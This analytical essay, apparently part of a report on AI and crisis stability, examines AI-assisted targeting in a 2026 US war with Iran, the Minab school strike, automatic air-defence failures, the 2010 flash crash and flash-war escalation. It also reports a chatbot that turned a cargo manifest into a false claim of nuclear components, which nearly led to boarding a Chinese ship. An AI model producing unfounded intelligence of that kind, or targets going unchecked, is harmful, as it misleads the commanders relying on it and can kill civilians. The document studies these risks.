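The argument that forces can hide from AI-assisted search is strongest for ships and mobile launchers and weakest for runways, which cannot move. But decoys and scattered aircraft protect a force only once they are in place, and commanders do not keep everything dispersed in peacetime because it is expensive and wears out crews. The opponent may therefore have a few hours or days at the start of a crisis when its targets are still easy to find, and it can see that time running out as aircraft leave their main bases and launchers leave their garrisons. Hiding could cancel most of what AI adds to search over a long war, but at the start the move into hiding might itself persuade the other side to fire.

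## AI targeting at scale: the American programme and the opening strikes on Iran

The Taiwan calculations assumed a figure for the gain from AI-assisted search. The United States now has wartime experience with such software. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used a program called the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites reports that the US military had never before used AI to select targets on such a scale. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Washington chose when to begin. The war is therefore good evidence of what a prepared first strike can do under favourable conditions, but not of how governments behave when they fear being struck first.

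### From sensor data to a target list

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software recognise objects in drone video. The American company Palantir built the current system, and NATO uses a version of it. Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

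*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how staff use Maven. The system combines satellite images, radar data and reports from human sources in one program. A large language model, in this war Anthropic's Claude, scans and summarises the relevant documents. Maven can then propose targets, rank them and compare ways of attacking each one, including the fuel and munitions required. Staff plan the strike by clicking and dragging.

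Targets come from two sources. Software may detect something that no analyst knew about, such as a launcher parked under trees. Other targets come from a list of known military sites. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has compiled this list over decades, and military lawyers examine it. For these targets, the software only helps to decide what to hit first and with which weapon. Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Those targets also create the most pressure to fire early.

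Approval used to pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, staff who match weapons to targets, lawyers, commanders and weapons crews. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven now dominates the process from the first intelligence inputs to the later reviews. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said on the record that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

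How much that person can check depends on the number of targets. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. With 1,000 targets and 48 hours, a single team would have less than three minutes for each target, while twenty teams dividing the list would have almost an hour. The Pentagon has not published how many people did this work before the attack on Iran. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of human oversight at machine speed and will have to redesign it. The paper points to British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Software can speed up the collection of facts for both questions, but it has no fixed rule for deciding whether a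 strike would be wise.

### Time and staff saved

The wartime figures for time saved are vague. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven reduced hours of work to minutes, and Albergotti likewise writes of hours or days of work condensed into minutes. Neither Bloomberg nor Albergotti specifies which task these times refer to, or how many mistakes people made before and after the change.

The best-known staffing figure for Maven comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven in these exercises could roughly match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is loose because the corps was training with targets its own side had set up, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

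The US Air Force made a more direct comparison in 2025, in a series of experiments known as DASH. It gave human battle managers and software the same simulated problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of threats. After the second experiment, Major General Robert Claude said that the software had produced plans within seconds, while people needed about a quarter of an hour, but that not all of the software's plans would have worked. After the third, the Air Force reported that the software was up to 90 per cent faster than people, who took about 19 minutes, and that 97 per cent of the best program's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of people's.

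That last comparison favours the machines, because it sets the best of several programs against human planners in general. It also covers only part of the kill chain. A plan counts as workable if the aircraft can reach the target with the right weapon, so the test would not reveal that the target was a school.

Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and the Air Force Times repeated in March 2026. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The system has probably improved since then, but nobody has published newer figures on the same basis. Better targeting does not necessarily spare civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

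Together, the measurements support the claim that AI makes planning much faster, but they give much less support to the claim that it makes identification more reliable. A commander deciding whether to fire first needs both fast planning and reliable identification.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the attack on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months.

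Agent Network, the project closest to targeting, is meant to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Other projects pair combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting, build better simulations, and turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The memo contains no rule about which steps of the kill chain a person must approve, although other Pentagon directives cover autonomous weapons and part of the strategy is in a classified annex.

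Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its makers and users intend. The memo does not define the word, and Hegseth may have meant something looser, such as coordination between offices. On either reading, the orders that follow favour speed. He called for the removal of "blockers" in testing, certification, contracting and data sharing, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials must measure how quickly they put new systems into use, and exercises that make no serious use of AI face a funding review.

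He also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That could leave very little time to learn where a new model fails. An officer who has learned over several months that a program confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers may have to start again when the next version arrives. If a crisis came in the same month, neither the officer nor the commander would know how far to trust the target list.

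The memo describes an "AI arms race" but names no rival country, referring only to "adversaries" and "the enemy". The most concrete benchmark for speed is the American technology industry. According to the War Department, Under Secretary Emil Michael told the armed forces to match the pace of the private AI sector. A military that tries to keep up with commercial releases will keep accelerating whatever China does, and Chinese planners are likely to see the acceleration as directed at them.

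Hegseth also required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" and told the department to avoid models whose makers restrict lawful military applications. But in November 2026 an Anthropic spokesman said that current frontier systems "are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

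On 30 September 2026, seven months into the war with Iran, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in normal use. It is to build and supply drones, robots and other autonomous systems for all the services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. Such commands are rarely created, and the last was Space Command in 2019. The Pentagon wants the new one running by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress, according to From the Trenches World Report's *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, a repost on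 a minor news site.

The memo and the new command are strong evidence of a peacetime race to adopt AI, but they are not evidence that the United States intends to fire first in a crisis with China or Russia. They do make hasty adoption more likely, which raises the chance that leaders will overestimate what a first strike can achieve.

### The first day of the war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The total had reached 13,000 a month later, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the armed forces had orders to pick targets whose destruction would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Naval sites of the Islamic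 Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which guards the Iranian side of the Strait of Hormuz and sometimes disrupts shipping there, were a high priority.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials acknowledged that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, which is close to the number struck. "Suggested" could mean that the software found a target in raw data or that it only moved a site up an existing list. The second is much likelier for fixed bases, which American analysts had been cataloguing for decades, so the similar totals do not show that a language model chose the opening bombardment.

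The attack also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. O'Connor credits Maven with helping that day's strikes in general, but this is not evidence that software located Khamenei. Still, faster search should help most with targets like a leader who moves between houses and bunkers. Albergotti cites the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as an example of AI applied to a moving target.

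Killing leaders may also lower the strike threshold, the risk of attack at which a country becomes willing to strike first. A ruler who expects to die in the first hour may set S, the value of being struck first, far lower than the country's losses would justify. That ruler could also authorise lower commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital, which keeps retaliation possible but makes a mistaken launch harder to prevent.

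### The school in Minab

On the same day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by the American station KEYT. Bloomberg says the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

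The school stood on land that had once belonged to an IRGC naval unit. Commercial satellite images show finished walls and separate entrances by 2017, and painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 commercial image, unless the staff had a poorer image or did not recognise what it showed.

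Humans therefore made the original error, years before Maven handled it. Within three weeks of the attack, Albergotti's sources said AI was not to blame and argued that it would probably have avoided the mistake. Comparing old and new satellite images could have caught the error, as could an internet search, since Iranian business listings included the school.

In Bloomberg's later account, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, AI played a larger part. The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Some Central Command personnel relied too much on the system, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.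 Palantir has reportedly since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it.

Both accounts can be true, because automation bias could have contributed even if the software did not misread an image. Officers at Central Command may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or a system had checked the site, much as the people in Skitka's experiments missed what their automated aid had not flagged.

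It is also doubtful that AI would have caught the mistake. In November 2026 the testing company Vals gave several commercial models satellite photographs of the area from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the military compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69 per cent of trials. The test was simplified and did not involve Maven. As IBTimes UK notes, it did not establish that any of the models had contributed to the February strike. But it weakens the argument that fresh images and a capable model would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

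Haste and staff cuts probably mattered as much as the software. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although the rules did not require a review. Three sources told CNN that military officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*, 2026).

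Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, pointed out that the United States had started the war by choice and that nobody had forced it to rush through a list of planned targets. In a crisis over Taiwan, the rush could be unavoidable. If experienced staff failed to spot a school that had been open for years, even though Washington chose the timing of the attack, they would probably make more such mistakes with Chinese missiles already in the air, and some could involve nuclear forces.

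Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the claim that AI contributed to the school strike rests mainly on unnamed officials, who may have their own reasons for blaming software or the political leaders who demanded speed. The Pentagon's inquiry was all but complete for months, but officials planned to hold back the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The administration has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day, in the town of Lamerd, were war crimes.

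### Iran's reply

The opening attack did not paralyse Iran. Within hours it was firing at American bases across the region, in what an Army report calls "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II". American and allied defences intercepted most of it, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. But on 1 March an Iranian drone that no radar had detected hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35.

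The unit was there partly because commanders were spreading out forces that Iran might target. They moved it from a nearby Army base to a working commercial port because they believed a civilian site would discourage an attack, according to the Army's report, as described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The port had bunkers and blast walls but little protection against drones. Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* cites sworn statements by soldiers that the Army had refused their request for a counter-drone system as "not a priority", and that small drones had hovered over the site the night before. Soldiers also told CBS News that they had seen intelligence before the war showing the location on an Iranian target list. Dispersal does not hide a force if the enemy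 already knows the new location, and the unit was less well defended at the port than at the base.

O'Connor wrote in late November that, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Khamenei's son had taken his place. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military victory.

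The trouble in the strait is especially significant because IRGC naval sites had been a priority on the first day. No public count separates the Iranian launchers, boats and drones that American forces failed to find from those they found but could not reach, or those Iran built later, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure was a failure to find targets. But the value of striking first depends on what survives, and we can infer little about that from a count of 13,000 targets hit.

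### Lessons for China and Russia

Suppose a first strike destroys 90 of an opponent's 100 missile launchers, and defences stop eight of the ten missiles fired in reply. The two that get through may destroy two buildings or a ship if they carry conventional warheads, or two cities if they carry nuclear ones. The same success in finding and hitting targets can therefore make F, the value of striking first, look high against Iran and catastrophically low against a nuclear power. A disarming strike on China or Russia would be worthwhile only if the search for launchers were close to perfect, and nothing in the war with Iran suggests that the search there was.

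American forces also had advantages against Iran that China and Russia would not allow them. They had decades to catalogue Iran's fixed sites and could decide when to attack. Maven depends on a constant flow of data from satellites, aircraft and distant computers, which Iran could do little to stop. China intends to attack those data links at the start of a war, and both China and Russia have weapons that can damage satellites. Camouflage is another difficulty. A Ukrainian drone developer told the Air Force Times that automatic targeting would find less than half of the targets on his front because the rest were hidden.

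Officials in Beijing or Moscow could still draw the opposite conclusion. The attacker's successes came on the first day and were easy to see, with more than 1,000 targets struck and the head of state dead. The failures emerged over months and had several possible causes. A Chinese planner could worry about that first day even without believing that the United States could win quickly, so better American targeting is enough to lower China's strike threshold. The planner might make waiting safer by hiding forces better or by preparing deputies to take over, as Iran evidently did, but preparing to fire sooner would be quicker and cheaper.

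American leaders may misread the war too. Hegseth announced the new command after Bloomberg had published its account of Minab and while Iran was still firing. He cited the fighting in Ukraine and the need for more speed and larger numbers. Those are reasonable lessons about drones, but they leave out the Iranian forces that were still able to fire after a month of heavy bombing. (The same war also produced a false AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship, an error that involved a nuclear power.)

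## Automatic air defence and the handing of decisions to machines

In the war with Iran, software proposed targets and people still approved the attacks. A warship's crew may not have time to approve firing at incoming missiles, so since at least the 1980s armed forces have used air-defence systems that can fire by themselves. The record of these systems shows why commanders hand decisions to machines and what can go wrong when they do. It is less clear that the same reasons will lead commanders to delegate attacks to machines.

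### A ship's time budget

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. The greatest distance at which a ship's radar can detect it, in kilometres, is roughly

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. (The factor 4.12 allows for the slight downward bending of radar waves in the atmosphere.) With the radar 20 metres up and the missile at 5 metres, the answer is 27.6 kilometres. A missile flying at 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 32 seconds. One flying at 290 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, needs about 95.

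The crew has only part of that time to decide. The radar has to distinguish the missile from waves and birds and track it long enough to establish its course. Someone has to judge that it is hostile and choose a weapon, and the interceptor then has to reach it. Suppose the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship. Because it may miss, the crew would like time for a second shot, after three seconds to see whether the first one worked.

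| Missile speed | Time to impact | Latest launch if the ship fires once | Latest first launch that leaves time for a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 m/s | 95 s | 73 s after detection | 63 s after detection |
| 850 m/s | 32 s | 22 s after detection | 7 s after detection |

The crew has about a minute to decide how to respond to the slower missile and seven seconds for the faster one. An attacker would probably send several missiles at once from different directions.

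Leys (2018) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that crews can set the Phalanx, a last-ditch defence system on US Navy ships, to track and engage incoming missiles automatically because they could lose the ship while waiting for a sailor's approval. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that American warships also have an automatic mode for their wider air and missile defences. Once people switch it on, the machine detects and shoots down threats. He added that armed forces have seldom used such modes in combat.

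Ships can also gain time by detecting the missile earlier. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up could detect the missile at about 235 kilometres, giving the crew more than four and a half minutes at the higher speed. That assumes the radar is powerful enough and its data link to the ship works. If an opponent shoots down the aircraft or jams the link, the crew has only 32 seconds again, which makes the automatic mode much harder to refuse.

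### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles came in too fast for operators to handle each step themselves.

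The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that none of them did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended.

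The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them on their screen. Their equipment sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted way of identifying friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

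American investigators blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules for firing and the crew's training. The British explanation is more useful, because transponders fail often enough that an air-defence system has to be designed for such failures. The Defense Science Board noted that this identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises. In the British account a person decided to fire, but this gave little protection because nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it.

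After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. Hawley describes how they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the new precaution left the batteries in automatic mode, bringing a launcher to ready allowed it to fire at once, and the first available one did. The interceptor's seeker found an American F/A-18 fighter instead of a ballistic missile.

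Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, so the two shootdowns amount to one in about 20,000 sorties. But there were only nine real missiles, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare error will make up a large share of engagements.

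The crews were also badly prepared to catch such errors. After 1991 the Army had cut training and put less experienced people in the crews, as though automation had made the job easier. Major General Michael Vane described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

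Afterwards, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles. The Army later added checks to the engagement process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training by much, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

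The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks require a largely automatic system. A war over Taiwan would probably involve both heavy missile attacks and many friendly aircraft in the air. If operators were slow to approve shots, missiles would get through, but fast automatic fire would endanger the aircraft.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Forge, an Australian defence website, blames Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system, for identifying the airliner as an attacking fighter. The US Navy's inquiry found instead that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing on a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. People in the command centre nevertheless reported that it was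 descending towards them and took it for an Iranian F-14. They had only a few minutes, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, and they interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected.

The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* misread data that were largely right. More automation, such as a display that made it obvious the airliner was climbing, might have prevented the *Vincennes* error. Anyone who wants to keep people in charge of such decisions also has to count human errors.

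The *Vincennes* shootdown was also, on a very small scale, a preemptive strike. The ship's captain fired because he believed the aircraft, which had not attacked, was about to. Iranian leaders called the shootdown deliberate, and The Forge quotes Ayatollah Khomeini urging Iranians to go to the front and fight America. But the fighting did not widen, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq less than three weeks later.

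### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

In both cases, a single mistake destroyed an aircraft. A flash war would instead involve a series of reactions between automated systems. It is named after the 2010 "flash crash" on the American stock market, which centred on the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the crash from trading records and the official report.

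At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. At one point they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

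The fund's program treated all this trading as demand. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, a rule to sell 9 per cent of volume raises sales from 900 contracts a minute to 7,200, even if the same few traders are passing the contracts back and forth. Volume during the crash and recovery was almost eight times its earlier level. The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in about 13 minutes, and by the end buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

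At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. Disruption lasted longer in some other securities. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level.

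Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. The traders' programs and the fund's were following ordinary instructions, and the market could collapse without any of them malfunctioning.

War has no equivalent of the five-second pause. All the E-mini traders used one exchange, which could halt them together without asking anyone's permission. No authority can switch off two opposing fleets, and missiles already in the air would keep flying if it could. A pause would also help whichever side needed time to reload, so the other side would have a reason to ignore it. Even the recovery worked in a way that war does not, because falling prices eventually attract buyers, while heavy losses may only make a government angrier. CME Group called for uniform rules on cancelling clearly mistaken trades. Nobody can cancel the sinking of a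 ship. (Governments can agree on hotlines and pauses in advance, but these depend on people choosing to use them.)

### How a flash war could start

Scharre made the comparison with markets in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), warning that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too fast. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said armed forces might reach that point by each automating a little more of the work of finding and attacking targets. If one side's machines make worse but faster decisions, its opponent may feel forced to speed up too. Neither side can test how its software will interact with the enemy's, because the enemy keeps its software secret. Scharre expected large-scale machine warfare to be several decades away, but the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command suggests that it wants to move faster.

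The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the same danger in a 2019 journal article, "When Speed Kills". University of Oxford's *When Speed Kills*, a summary of a lecture he gave on the subject, lists crisis instability and wartime escalation among the possible results. Crisis instability works through the strike threshold and can arise even if every weapon on both sides still needs human approval. Flash war, by contrast, is a form of wartime escalation and can happen even if neither side fears being struck first.

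Leys explains why better engineering might not prevent a flash war. A system that always responds the same way is easy for the enemy to exploit, so designers will want some unpredictability. Each side will also keep replacing its software, so what it learned from one encounter may not hold for the next.

Automatic defence is not enough to start this process. If two ships fire only at missiles coming towards them, shooting down a missile gives neither ship anything new to shoot at. The exchange can grow only if somebody connects defence to attack. Suppose one fleet's system automatically shoots down a drone that comes too close. The other fleet's software has orders to destroy any radar that guides a shot at its aircraft, so it fires at the ship carrying the radar. The first fleet has authorised automatic return fire against any ship that launches a missile. Each order looks like self-defence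 to the officers who wrote it, but together they turn the loss of a drone into a battle between fleets. (RAND has explored a crisis between fast machines in a war game.)

Scharre would keep people in charge of such decisions in a crisis, partly because they can follow vague instructions. A government can tell an officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and the officer will probably see that the drone is not worth a battle. Scharre is less confident that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

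### From defence to attack

A ship's crew must decide quickly how to respond to an incoming missile, because it will hit the ship if nobody acts. Decisions to attack are seldom as urgent. An air base will still be there in an hour, so a commander usually loses very little by waiting for a lawyer's opinion. The decision is harder when the target may disappear before anyone has approved the attack.

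Suppose a mobile launcher will stay in the open for 15 minutes. Software takes one minute to find it and plan an attack, a person takes five minutes to approve the attack, and the missile flies at 850 metres per second. From 300 kilometres away, the missile takes about six minutes and arrives in time even with human approval. From 600 kilometres, it takes almost twelve minutes and arrives in time only without approval. From 800 kilometres, it arrives too late either way. With these numbers, skipping approval makes a difference only between about 460 and 710 kilometres. A commander who can move the missiles closer or keep an armed drone circling overhead can leave the decision to a person.

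Losing track of a launcher is also less final than losing a ship, because the attacker may find the launcher again the next day. The pressure to shoot comes close to that of missile defence only when the launcher is about to fire, its missiles would do serious harm and there will be no second chance to stop it. During a war, all three conditions might hold many times a day. Before the first shot, they would hold only if the commander had already concluded that an attack was coming. That is the judgement software is worst placed to make from a picture of a launcher, and a mistaken shot at that point would start the war.

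Militaries delegated some attack decisions to machines long before modern AI. Leys describes the American CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that waits underwater until it detects the sonar signature of an enemy ship. People decide where to place it, and it then fires without further human approval. Commanders have accepted this where communication is difficult and civilians are few. A strait with heavy jamming and many ferries would meet only the first condition.

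The boundary between defence and attack can also move. A captain who doubts that the ship can stop a fast missile would rather destroy the aircraft carrying it, which means firing earlier and at something that has not yet attacked. The captain of the *Vincennes* made this kind of decision. If missiles become faster, navies may allow their automatic modes to fire at aircraft and then at ships, and describe each step as defence.

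### What slows a war down

Missile flight times are a weaker safeguard against flash war than they seem. Software can trade in thousandths of a second, while a missile fired at a fleet 300 kilometres away needs about six minutes at 850 metres per second and 17 minutes at 290. A flash war would also be limited by the number of missiles ships carry. But in 2010 the price of E-mini futures took 13 minutes to fall, and the people watching could not work out in that time what was happening or how to stop it. Flight times also offer no protection in jamming or cyber attacks, where the effect can be almost immediate.

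Human orders are a stronger safeguard for now. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge. The United States used cyber attacks instead. If software had been authorised to respond within seconds, he would not have had time to change his mind. People can also escalate a conflict without automation, as happened in February 2018. Israel shot down an Iranian drone and bombed the base it had come from, Syria shot down an Israeli fighter, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences. That exchange was slow enough for Russia to step in and help end it.

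Automation can also give people more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that the need to fight at machine speed could increase unintended escalation, but they expect automation, used well, to give leaders more time in a crisis. A captain who trusts the ship's automatic defence can let an unidentified aircraft come closer before deciding what it is.

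Such defences raise the strike threshold if they reduce the loss from being struck first by a larger proportion than the loss from striking first. The earlier example had a threshold of 0.40, with striking first worth −40 and being struck first −100. If better defences change these values to −35 and −60, the threshold rises to 0.58. But defences also protect a side that has struck first, because they have to stop only the missiles its opponent has left. If the values change to −25 and −70, the threshold falls to about 0.36. A small stock of interceptors is more likely to lower the threshold, since it could run out against a full salvo but might stop a weak reply.

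## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and its central claim came from a chatbot. People made every decision, and no machine could fire. The officers involved probably had hours to decide, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and relied on a machine that could fire by itself.

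### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

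Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says officials treated the report as regular intelligence. All four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, found the mistake and stopped the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

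These accounts all rest on CNN's four unnamed sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command gave no immediate comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was going.

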